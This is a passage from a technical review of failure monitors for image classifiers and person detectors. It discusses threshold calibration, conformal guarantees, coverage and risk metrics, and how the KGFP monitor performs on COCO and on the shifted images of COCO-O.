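Safe images from familiar conditions are easy to get, but the monitor matters most in conditions that nobody foresaw. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, examined whether other tuning images give better thresholds. They combined three sets of small photographs, two networks and four scoring methods into 24 monitors for image classifiers. Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time, of the same three kinds that Guérin and colleagues used: unknown classes, altered images and attacks on the network. For every monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold on four different sets:

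- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in question
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine.

The experiments consisted of 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs. The threshold was initially chosen to maximize the F1 score, and in 116 runs the resulting monitor rejected every test image. F1 gives no credit for correctly accepted images. For example, if a tuning set contains 900 errors and 100 correct predictions, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95.

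The first remedy they tried was to repeat examples of the rarer label until the two labels were roughly balanced. The second was to replace F1 with the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0.

Thresholds tuned on the actual threat performed best, so a test that tunes and evaluates on the same kind of threat overstates how well a monitor will handle an unexpected one. Tuning on the other eight threats did not work as well, and adding the actual threat to those eight made no significant difference, which Dang and colleagues attribute to dilution. When the threat is unknown, they recommend tuning only on familiar images, using the g-mean.

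They illustrate this with one monitor and one attack, a case they picked because the thresholds differed so much. The thresholds here maximise the g-mean:

| Tuning images | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and this attack | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and the other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

The AUROC is 0.848 in all three rows.

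Some of these findings carry over to person detection. The problem with F1 is arithmetic, so it can occur with any monitor whose tuning set consists mostly of failures. The ranking of the tuning sets is less certain to hold, because a detector can fail on only part of an image. For example, fog may hide one pedestrian and leave three others visible. The statistical tests compare ranks across many runs, so they show which approach tends to win but not by how much. Dang and colleagues list object detection as future work.

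They also tested KGFP's rule, which sets the cut-off to accept 95% of the correct predictions in the tuning set. The g-mean gave more balanced monitors that caught more errors, while the 95% rule rejected fewer correct predictions. That result doesn't justify using the g-mean in a car, because the g-mean gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting correct predictions, however rare errors are. A monitor that rejected 31.9% of safe frames would flag about 11,500 of them an hour.

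### Conformal calibration

Reading a cut-off from a sorted list gives the desired rate on the images in the list. Conformal calibration is a version of the same procedure that comes with a guarantee for the next image, whatever the distribution of the scores. Sandireddy's paper contains a short form of the rule. Applied to safe images and cosines, it works as follows. Sort the n calibration cosines from lowest to highest, compute

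k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding down, and flag any new image whose cosine is below the k-th lowest.

Suppose there are 19 safe images, the lowest cosines are 0.74, 0.81 and 0.86, and α is 10%. Then k = 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the cut-off is 0.81. The 19 cosines divide the scale into 20 intervals, and a new safe image is equally likely to land in each. Only the lowest two intervals lie below 0.81, so the probability of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. With α at 1%, k would be 0, and only a cut-off that never raises an alarm would guarantee the target, because a cut-off that can raise alarms needs at least 99 safe images to guarantee 1%.

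Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value:

u = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1)

An image with a cosine of 0.78 has one calibration score below it, so u = 2/20 = 0.1, and the monitor flags it at α = 10%. The p-value lets the user change α later without going back to the scores.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a designer might draw, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can give too many false alarms for as long as the system runs. With 19 images and a 10% target, the actual false-alarm rate is above 10% for 42% of calibration sets and above 20% for about 8%. They also give a stricter version that holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets but makes the detector somewhat less sensitive. This variation hardly matters for KGFP. If half of its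 6,400 images were safe, the choice of calibration set would typically move the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Designers can apply the rule to unsafe images instead. It then limits the share of failures that the monitor misses, but not the false-alarm rate. Sandireddy did this with the fire detectors. A target of 5% missed images led to false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the harmless images, and a target of 1% raised this to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The detectors produced no box for some fires, even at a confidence of 0.001, so the only threshold that catches those fires flags every image. KGFP would have the same difficulty with an unsafe image whose two vectors nearly coincide.

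The limit also applies only to the overall miss rate across all such images. With a target of 5% and the highest box confidence as the score, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which was offset by a lower miss rate on easier images. A monitor with a limit on missed failures could similarly miss few failures by day but many at night.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to adapt the threshold to the scene. Its monitor is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model predicts whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. For each new frame, the method computes a threshold from the scores of calibration frames, giving more weight to frames the model treats as similar. It then adds a correction, computed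 on a second set of held-out frames, that restores the guarantee. It does all this separately for safe and unsafe frames.

The target in the simulator tests was to flag 90% of the unsafe frames. These are the results for the two models:

| Method | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | 4.6% and 39.1% | 0.3% and 1.9% |
| One conformal threshold for all scenes | 77.5% and 80.5% | 27.7% and 30.4% |
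| Threshold adapted to the scene | 89.6% and 88.4% | 51.8% and 44.5% |

Adapting the threshold brought the monitor close to its target, but false alarms rose by more than detections did. The published figures don't rule out that lowering the single threshold would have had a similar effect. The adapted monitor also flagged half of all safe frames, which makes it hard to use.

### When new images differ from the calibration images

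With one threshold for all scenes, both models fell about ten points short of the target that conformal calibration is supposed to guarantee. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Marques and colleagues tested on scenarios absent from the calibration set and used frames from continuous drives, both of which violate this assumption.

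KGFP's calibration violates the exchangeability assumption less obviously. KGFP was not trained on the images used to obtain the 0.843 figure, but YOLOv8l was. A new photograph is therefore not exchangeable with those images, even if it comes from the same source.

This could raise or lower the cut-off. The detector's features may fit its own training images unusually well, which would raise their cosines. The cut-off would then be too high, and KGFP would flag more than 5% of new safe images. But the detector also finds some difficult people in its training images whom it would have missed elsewhere. Those images count as safe, and if they have low cosines, they pull the cut-off down. The paper doesn't report the false-alarm rate that the frozen cut-off produces on COCO's validation images, which would show whether it is too high or too low. A better calibration would also be easy. Sandireddy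 split one labelled test set in half at random, calibrated on one half, measured on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The 2,693 COCO validation images with people would be enough for the same procedure.

A change of conditions can have a much larger effect. Taylor and colleagues calibrated the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x, a larger version of KGFP's detector, so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought this back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. Choosing the right threshold also requires recognising the conditions, and their attempts to recognise the weather from the camera image failed to pick out fog. These figures are for a detector's boxes, but a monitor's alarm threshold also relies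 on conditions matching those during calibration. Zimmermann and colleagues kept their threshold of 0.843 for the unfamiliar images of COCO-O, where nothing guarantees a rate of 5%.

If designers know how the mix of images will change, they can weight the calibration scores. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes the standard method, in which each score's weight is how common such images are in deployment divided by how common they are in the calibration set. If a quarter of the calibration images show night scenes but half of the deployment frames will, each night image gets a weight of 2 and each day image a weight of 2/3. This works only if the calibration set contains some images of every kind that will occur, so it doesn't help with kinds that nobody anticipated.

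*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using a classifier's own predictions as labels. A failure monitor recalibrated this way would have to supply its own labels, even though its threshold is in doubt.

A threshold could also adjust itself during operation. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule of this kind. If higher scores are worse, q is the current threshold, and e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, the update after each frame is

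q ← q + η(e − α)

Each alarm raises the threshold a little, and each frame without an alarm lowers it by less. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate is α, however the images change. With α = 5%, the system therefore flags 5% of frames in the long run, whether the detector is failing on none of them or on half.

Atarmla also calculates how many extra alarms a fault can produce. If the scores worsen by a fixed amount δ and stay there, the monitor raises about δ/η extra alarms in total. With η = 0.01 and a lasting change of 0.2, it raises 20 and then treats the new state as normal. If the scores instead worsen by c per frame, the alarm rate rises by only c/η. At 10 frames a second, a drift of 0.00001 per frame would worsen the scores by 0.36 in an hour but raise the alarm rate only from 5% to 5.1%. Dirt building up on a lens could therefore go unnoticed. A frozen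 threshold would at least produce more and more alarms, which is a good argument for freezing it and having someone investigate any lasting rise in alarms.

### Combining evidence from several frames

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one suspicious frame. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small AI devices, raises an alarm when at least two of the last three results look abnormal. If each is abnormal with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm is

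3p²(1 − p) + p³

For safe frames with p = 5%, this is 0.7%, and for unsafe frames with p = 60%, it is 65%. The rule seems to remove most false alarms and catch slightly more failures. But the calculation assumes that frames are independent, and neighbouring video frames aren't. If three successive frames always got the same verdict, the rule would change nothing and the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%. The real benefit lies somewhere between these two cases, and designers have to measure it on video rather than on a collection of separate photographs like COCO.

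One way around this problem is to calibrate on whole drives. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots during tasks, records the score's largest deviation in each successful run and sets the threshold from these values. The guarantee then limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm, even if frames within a run are highly correlated. However, each run counts as only one calibration example, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 successful runs.

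In *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026), evidence accumulates from frame to frame. The task is to notice when a tracker, which follows one object through a video, has lost it. Each frame t gets a quality value M between 0 and 1, and the user sets a minimum acceptable quality ε. A running total X starts at 1 and changes with every frame:

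Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ × (1 + bₜ(ε − Mₜ))

The factor bₜ, computed from earlier frames, controls how much the new frame changes X. X falls when the frame is good and rises when it is bad. The alarm sounds when X reaches 1/α, which is 10 for an α of 10%. With ε = 0.55 and bₜ = 0.9, a frame of quality 0.15 multiplies X by 1.36, so eight such frames in a row raise it from 1 to 11.7.

The rule resembles a bet in a game that is fair or worse for the player. Someone who starts such a game with 1 coin has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10. Likewise, if the expected quality at every frame, given everything before it, is at least ε, X has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however long the video runs. The frames don't need to be independent.

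In tests with two trackers on four video collections, the false-alarm rate stayed below 10% in every test. The average delay was about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds on one collection (21 to 28 frames at 10 frames a second) and 3.4 to 5.9 seconds on another (102 to 178 frames at 30 frames a second). At 40 km/h, a car covers 22 metres in two seconds.

Measuring the quality of each frame for these results also required annotated boxes, which a deployed system doesn't have. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tried the tracker's confidence instead, but in one of their examples the tracker drifted off a sheep while its confidence stayed high, so no alarm was raised. Such a test could use KGFP's cosine, but the guarantee would then apply to the average cosine, not to missed people. A long, dark but safe street with low cosines would eventually trigger an alarm.

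The small gain in TRIM from using four frames instead of one suggests that the extra frames may also contain little new information. A test over several frames is best suited to lasting problems, such as fog or a dirty lens. A pedestrian who steps out from between two vans may be in the car's path within a second, and collecting eight frames at 10 frames a second takes most of that time.

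## Measuring the gain on familiar images

Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on the 2,693 COCO validation images that contain people, with 10,777 annotated people in total. The images are familiar because they come from the same collection as the training images, but neither YOLOv8l nor KGFP was trained on them. KGFP acted as a gate, with its threshold kept at the value set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

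The main measure is person recall among accepted images. The chance level is 64.3%, the detector's recall without a gate, because rejecting images at random would not change recall on average.

| Gate | Input | Training images | Person recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | – |
| KGFP | YOLOv8l and DINO | safe and unsafe | 84.5% | 0.929 |
| Classifier | DINO | safe and unsafe | 69.1% | not reported |
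| ViM | DINO | safe only | 65.2% | not reported |
| ViM | YOLOv8l | safe only | 65.5% | 0.533 |
| GRAM | YOLOv8l | safe only | 65.4% | 0.525 |
| Nearest neighbours | YOLOv8l | safe only | 65.1% | 0.543 |

KGFP gains 20.2 percentage points and the classifier on DINO embeddings gains 4.8. The other four gain only about one point each.

### Where the missed people go

YOLOv8l found about 6,930 of the 10,777 people and missed about 3,850, with or without the KGFP gate. Recall rises on the remaining images because the gate sets aside images where the misses are concentrated.

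Zimmermann and colleagues report a 56.6% reduction in missed people by comparing two different sets of images. The detector misses 35.7% of the people in all images and 15.5% of those in the accepted images. Whether people in the rejected images are safer depends on the fallback, which is what the system does after an alarm, such as slowing down or asking an operator to look. If the fallback does nothing, the system misses as many people as it would without the alarm.

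The 56.6% figure understates KGFP's benefit in another respect. The detector found 6,930 people in total, so it can't have found more than that in the accepted images. At a recall of 84.5%, those images therefore contain at most 6,930 / 0.845 = 8,200 people, of whom at most about 1,270 are missed. At least two thirds of all missed people, or about 2,580, must then be in images that KGFP flagged, where a good fallback would have a chance to deal with them.

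### How many images remain

A gate can reach high recall by accepting only a few easy images, so recall among accepted images means little without coverage, the share of all images that the gate accepts. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on networks that can decline to answer, pairs coverage with selective risk, the average error on the accepted inputs. Changing the threshold trades coverage against risk, and a plot of the two shows all the available trade-offs.

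Suppose a test set has 600 safe images and 400 unsafe ones, and a gate rejects 5% of the safe images and 75% of the unsafe ones:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 100 | 670 |
| Handed to the fallback | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| All images | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 67%. The share of unsafe images falls from 40% overall to 100 / 670 = 15% among the accepted ones, a clear improvement, but the gate still accepts those 100 unsafe images without a warning. The fallback has to handle a third of all images, not the one in twenty that a "5% false-alarm rate" may suggest.

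Coverage also depends on the share of images that are safe. If only 200 of the 1,000 images were safe, the same gate would accept 190 safe images and 200 unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but coverage would drop to 39%, and more than half of the accepted images would be unsafe.

The KGFP paper doesn't give coverage in its text or tables. Its only plot of COCO results shows person recall and precision against the false-alarm rate, which counts only safe images. Zimmermann and colleagues also define the true positive rate at 5% false alarms, which measures the share of unsafe images the gate catches, but they report neither its value nor the number of unsafe test images. A reader could calculate coverage from those two numbers. Other researchers should be able to compute it directly from the published code, models and features.

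If the scores of safe and unsafe images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.929 would mean that the gate catches about 67% of unsafe images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Coverage would then be about 70% if 40% of the test images are unsafe, and 64% if half of them are. KGFP therefore probably set aside around a third of the images, but real scores rarely follow such curves, so the true share could be quite different.

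### Counting over all images

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that make it harder to overlook coverage. In their simplest form, all three are shares of the whole test set:

- **Safety gain** is the share of images that are unsafe and rejected.
- **Residual hazard** is the share that are unsafe and accepted.
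- **Availability cost** is the share that are safe and rejected.

In the example above, these are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.03. Coverage is 1 minus the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost, or 0.67. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by the share of unsafe images, 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. Its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of safe images, 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%.

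In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together caught 48% of the detector's errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors did catch about half of the errors, but that figure alone makes them look much more useful than they were.

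*Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) uses this kind of check to evaluate failure detectors for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in video. It compares each one with the same number of alarms at random frames, averaged over 1,000 draws. In the 1,000-image example, 330 random rejections would catch about 132 unsafe images, compared with 300 for the gate.

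Even a full set of image counts can give a poor idea of how many accidents a monitor prevents. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and the consistency of the boxes from frame to frame, and stopped the car when something looked wrong. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. When the results were counted by image, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, which looks very good. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it reduced the time the car spent driving by 80 percentage points. Driving time fell so much partly because a stop ended the drive, so the car lost all the remaining frames after a single false alarm. The COCO test counts people in separate photographs, so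 it can't reveal such effects.

### Summaries over all thresholds

AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe images, which is convenient for comparing scores but hides the cost of running a gate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) makes this objection. Each rejected input needs special handling, for example by a larger model or a human expert, so coverage determines what the system costs to operate. The paper recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. In the notation of *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for N inputs sorted from most to least trusted,

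AURC = (1/N) Σᵢ R₍ᵢ₎

where R₍ᵢ₎ is the share of errors among the i most trusted inputs. A lower value is better.

This average also has a flaw, because it gives too much weight to unsafe images that rank as highly trusted. Suppose one of four images is unsafe. If it ranks third, the four risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. If it ranks first, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A gate that accepts the top three images lets the unsafe one through in both cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC for this weighting and recommends counting accepted failures as a share of all inputs, which is the same idea as the residual hazard.

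Zimmermann and colleagues report a different average, that of person recall over all false-alarm rates. KGFP scores 90.4%, compared with 65.6% to 67.5% for GRAM, nearest neighbours and ViM. For precision, the share of person boxes that are correct, KGFP averages 98.2% and the other three average 89.4% to 94.1%. These averages confirm that KGFP ranks images far better than the three baselines. They are less useful for choosing a gate, because they mostly cover settings that nobody would use, such as rejecting half of all safe images.

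Coverage at a target risk is a more practical summary. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it for software that identifies molecules. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate, and the evaluator reports how many inputs the system can accept without exceeding it. For a person detector, this could be the share of images that can be accepted if the detector may miss at most 5% of the people in them. That limit would be demanding for KGFP, whose accepted images still have a miss rate of 15.5%.

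### How fair the comparison is

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that KGFP had failure labels while GRAM, nearest neighbours and ViM did not, and they point to two fairer rivals trained on the same labels. One is the classifier on DINO embeddings, and the other is the version of KGFP with a classifier head instead of the cosine, which reached 83.7%. Sorting the results by input and training data gives a clearer picture:

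| Training images | DINO only | YOLOv8l only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only | 65.2% | 65.1% to 65.5% | not tested |
| Safe and unsafe | 69.1% | not tested | 83.7% to 84.5% |

With DINO alone, the labelled classifier is only 3.9 points better than ViM. Adding the detector's features gives about another 15 points, so most of KGFP's success seems to require access to the detector.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that combining both sources is essential, but the table shows only that DINO does poorly without the detector's features. The test of those features without DINO is missing. DINO would be adding very little if a network trained on YOLOv8l's features alone reached 83%, whereas a result of 72% would be strong evidence for including DINO.

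A baseline that needs even less computation would use the boxes that the detector discards. In the detectors that Miller and colleagues analysed, most missed objects had a well-placed box among those discarded. A monitor could count the person boxes with confidences between, say, 0.1 and 0.5, and flag images with many of them. Many of these boxes would cover only background, so the monitor might perform poorly. But monitors trained only on confidence scores did fairly well in *LFA*, so this baseline is worth including in the table.

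### What a fuller test would report

Coverage is the most important missing number, ideally reported with the counts of safe and unsafe images on each side of the gate. The test set should also include images without people. COCO's validation set has 4,952 images with annotated objects, but KGFP was tested only on the 2,693 that contain people. KGFP's label counts an image without people as safe because the detector has nobody to miss, so any alarm on such an image is false. KGFP wasn't trained or calibrated on these images. They would make up nearly all of the frames on an empty motorway, and the published results don't include how often KGFP would flag them.

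Recall and coverage should be given at several false-alarm rates. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) shows what a single setting can hide. It uses a detector to judge the relative positions of two objects in a picture, and the detector may decline to answer. Its accuracy is 79.7% when it answers 46.7% of the questions and 77.5% when it answers 99.2% of them. Someone who saw only the higher accuracy wouldn't know that the detector had declined more than half of the questions. For KGFP, results at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% would be more relevant to a car than those at 5%. However, COCO is too small for the 0.1% rate, because if half of the 2,693 images are safe, 0.1% of them is one or two images.

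Results by object size and crowding are needed because a gate can raise recall just by changing which people remain in the accepted images. Suppose half of the images show four large people each and half show four small ones, and the detector finds 90% of the large people and 40% of the small ones, independently of each other. Recall is 65%. A gate that rejects a random 80% of the images with small people raises it to 82%. Its false-alarm rate is only 3%, because the detector almost never finds all four small people. Recall within each size group stays the same, because the gate has no information about which people the detector missed. If KGFP's gain persisted among images with people of similar size and number, that would be much stronger evidence that the score reflects the detector's failures and not just difficult scenes.

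The results need intervals that reflect both the choice of test images and the randomness of training. For the first, evaluators can draw 2,693 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute recall and coverage, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. They should draw whole images instead of individual people, because the results for people in one photograph are related. For the second, they would have to train KGFP several times. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) similarly reports a medical classifier's AURC for each of five divisions of the data, with the mean and standard deviation. It warns that pooling the predictions can give a noticeably different value because the confidence scales differ. Each retrained KGFP would likewise need its own threshold. The 15-point lead over the DINO classifier is probably too large to be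 due to chance.

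## Performance when deployment differs from training

KGFP's gain of 20 percentage points was measured on photographs collected in the same way as its training images. A deployed camera will also record fog, unfamiliar places and people who look unlike those in COCO, and its lens and electronics may process light differently. Researchers call these differences distribution shift. A shift can harm the detector, the embedding or KGFP's learned comparison, and KGFP matters most when the detector gets worse.

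### Changes in appearance, content and camera

Fog, darkness and low sun change how a scene looks but not what is in it. They reduce contrast, so a distant person has less effect on the detector's features. The foundation-model embedding may barely change, as happened with DINOv2 under synthetic fog in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues. KGFP then compares weakened detector features with a nearly normal embedding, a combination that was probably rare in its training. The angle between the two vectors may widen and trigger an alarm, but KGFP's training does not ensure this.

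Deployment images can differ from training images in content, for example by showing a person in a mascot costume. Even when the image is sharp, the detector may score the person as background. The foundation-model embedding is more likely to reflect the costume. However, KGFP learned from COCO which combinations of detector features and embeddings accompany missed objects, and those training images may have included few or no costumes.

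It is harder to predict how well a detector will work with a new camera or at a new site. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained YOLOv8l detectors on thermal images from two cameras that had filmed the same drone flights from different viewpoints. On the second camera's images, the detector trained on the first camera reached an mAP of 45.9%, compared with 69.0% for the detector trained on the second. On the first camera's images, the detector trained on the second camera did almost as well as the one trained on the first (61.4% against 62.5%). In one sequence, the contrast of the whole image suddenly changed, apparently because the camera had readjusted itself, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible.

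Switching between ordinary cameras can cause similar losses. *UniISP* (2026), a paper on image processing for detectors, uses low-light photographs of people, bicycles and cars. Its system reached an mAP of 38.4% on Nikon images when trained on Nikon images and 32.1% when trained on Sony images.

Embeddings also contain information about the camera that took the photograph. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) masked 95% of each photograph to hide most of the scene, then trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from the embedding. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 20% for every model trained on images and text, such as CLIP, and 30% for some of them. It did not exceed 30% for any self-supervised model, such as DINO.

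These traces also affect which images count as similar. For CLIP, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) attribute networks' sensitivity to lens and compression traces to the training data. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens help a network predict the caption. In one experiment, they recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting. The more strongly class and setting were linked, the more the network relied on compression traces, and with strong links it became worse at recognising ordinary images. Networks became much less sensitive to such traces when training included random colour changes, blur and greyscale, all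 of which are used in training DINOv2.

KGFP's own small networks could learn a similar shortcut. If the detector misses more objects in grainy COCO photographs than in clean ones, the networks may learn to associate grain with a low cosine. A cleaner camera would then raise the cosine of every frame, including frames with a missed person. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test a change of camera, so the size of this effect is unknown.

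### The COCO-O images

Their test of unfamiliar images uses COCO-O, a dataset that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built from web searches. Each search combined a word for the type of image with one or more COCO classes. Searching for "cartoon" and "dog" mostly returns pictures with a single dog in the middle, so they also searched for combinations such as "cartoon", "dog" and "car" to get busier scenes. They limited the number of images per search to keep the classes balanced. The dataset has 6,782 images with 26,624 annotated objects.

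The six domains are ordered by how much detail the objects keep. The last column gives the mAP of a standard Faster R-CNN, which reaches 37.4% on COCO.

| Domain | Content | Images | Faster R-CNN mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | photographs in rain, snow or fog | 961 | 25.1% |
| Painting | mostly watercolours | 954 | 23.3% |
| Handmade | origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 16.3% |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 13.9% |
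| Tattoo | drawings on skin | 918 | 10.1% |
| Sketch | line drawings without colour or texture | 992 | 9.8% |

Mao and colleagues describe weather as the only domain with purely appearance-based shifts. In the others, the object is made of a different material or drawn with only a few lines. Some images have poor light, small objects or blur, but no domain is dedicated to these conditions. The annotators also counted animated characters, such as the Powerpuff Girls, as people.

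### KGFP with its COCO threshold

Zimmermann and colleagues rightly kept the COCO threshold of 0.843 for all six domains, since a deployed system usually has no labels from a new environment. The table shows person recall among accepted images.

| Images | No gate | KGFP | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
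| Painting | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Handmade | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Cartoon | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Tattoo | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Sketch | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| COCO-O average | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |

KGFP improves recall in every domain, but only by 2.4 to 6.5 points, so the detector still misses about two thirds of the people in accepted images on average. The weather photographs raise average recall. For the five kinds of artwork alone, recall rises from 21.8% to 26.8%.

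The KGFP paper reports a person recall of at most 71.4% in any new visual domain, which contradicts its conclusion that recall is 85% on new domains as well as on familiar data. The paper also labels its COCO-O results "5% FPR" but doesn't give the false-alarm rate that the COCO threshold produced on COCO-O.

The weather result is the most relevant one for a car. KGFP's gain fell from 20.2 points on COCO to 5.3 on the weather photographs, so Zimmermann and colleagues are too generous in describing the result as close to KGFP's performance on familiar data. Without a gate, the detector found slightly more of the people in the weather photographs than in COCO, so people were no harder to detect in these images. The calculation that put at least two thirds of COCO's missed people in flagged images gives a minimum of only 22% for the weather photographs, though the true share may be higher. Most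 of the loss is therefore probably due to the monitor rather than the detector.

ViM does best on sketches, and nearest neighbours does best on handmade objects. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that in such extreme styles an image's unfamiliarity is related to whether the detector fails. This seems right, since AUROC rises from COCO to COCO-O for both methods, from 0.543 to 0.689 for nearest neighbours and from 0.533 to 0.662 for ViM. KGFP's AUROC falls from 0.929 to 0.803. KGFP still ranks images clearly better than the other two, but its average recall is only 1.4 points higher than that of nearest neighbours, which is not the large margin described in the abstract.

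Even this comparison is uncertain without coverage figures. A nearest-neighbour check with a threshold set on ordinary photographs may reject nearly all sketches, in which case its 32.7% would come from a handful of images. GRAM's recall on cartoons, handmade objects and tattoos is identical to the ungated detector's, so it probably flagged almost nothing there. The detector finds fewer than one in ten people in tattoos, so a good monitor would reject nearly every tattoo image containing people. KGFP's recall of 11.9% on tattoos doesn't show whether it rejected most of these images or only a few.

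In two domains, using the classifier trained on DINO embeddings alone as a gate gave slightly lower recall than using no gate. Recall among the images it accepted was 8.2% for tattoos and 65.2% for weather.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A shift can move all the scores up or down without changing their order, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes a frozen threshold perform very differently. The invented cosines below show two ways this can happen with KGFP's threshold of 0.843.

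| Camera | Safe images | Unsafe images | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.80, 0.71, 0.60 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| New camera A | 0.87, 0.84, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.70, 0.61, 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New camera B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In every row, the safe image has the higher cosine in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. Camera A lowers every cosine by 0.10, which makes the system stop for most safe images. Camera B compresses the cosines towards 1, so the monitor raises no alarms. Camera B's failure is more dangerous because it looks like normal operation. A new threshold would solve both problems. For camera B, a threshold of 0.94 would again catch three of the four failures without a false alarm.

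The drone detectors are a real example, with confidence scores in place of cosines. Lenhard and colleagues trained one detector on the CST Anti-UAV dataset. On test images from the same dataset, it had an mAP of 74.7% and missed 53.7% of the drones at a confidence threshold of 0.25. On images from one of the two cameras described above, its mAP was 54.3%, but it missed 93.4% of the drones at the same threshold. An mAP of 54.3% is possible only if the detector finds about half of the drones or more at some lower threshold. Much of the increase in missed drones therefore came from correct boxes whose confidence had dropped below 0.25.

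Some evidence suggests that KGFP's threshold was too lenient on COCO-O, as with camera B. When Zimmermann and colleagues averaged person recall over all false-alarm rates instead of using the frozen threshold, recall was 21.6 points higher on COCO-O, at 55.8%, but only 5.9 points higher on COCO. A stricter threshold would therefore have helped much more on COCO-O. But this average includes settings that reject most of the safe images, so it doesn't show that a usable threshold exists. The frozen threshold's false-alarm rate in each domain would show directly whether it was too lenient.

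The drop in AUROC is a separate problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. At an AUROC of 0.803, a random unsafe image has a higher cosine similarity than a random safe one about one time in five, compared with one in fourteen on COCO.

### What drawings say about fog and night

Drawings and tattoos are a useful test of whether a monitor trained only on photographs still ranks images sensibly when the detector fails on most of them. KGFP does so to a fair extent. A monitor whose AUROC fell to 0.5 on cartoons would be hard to trust in any new environment.

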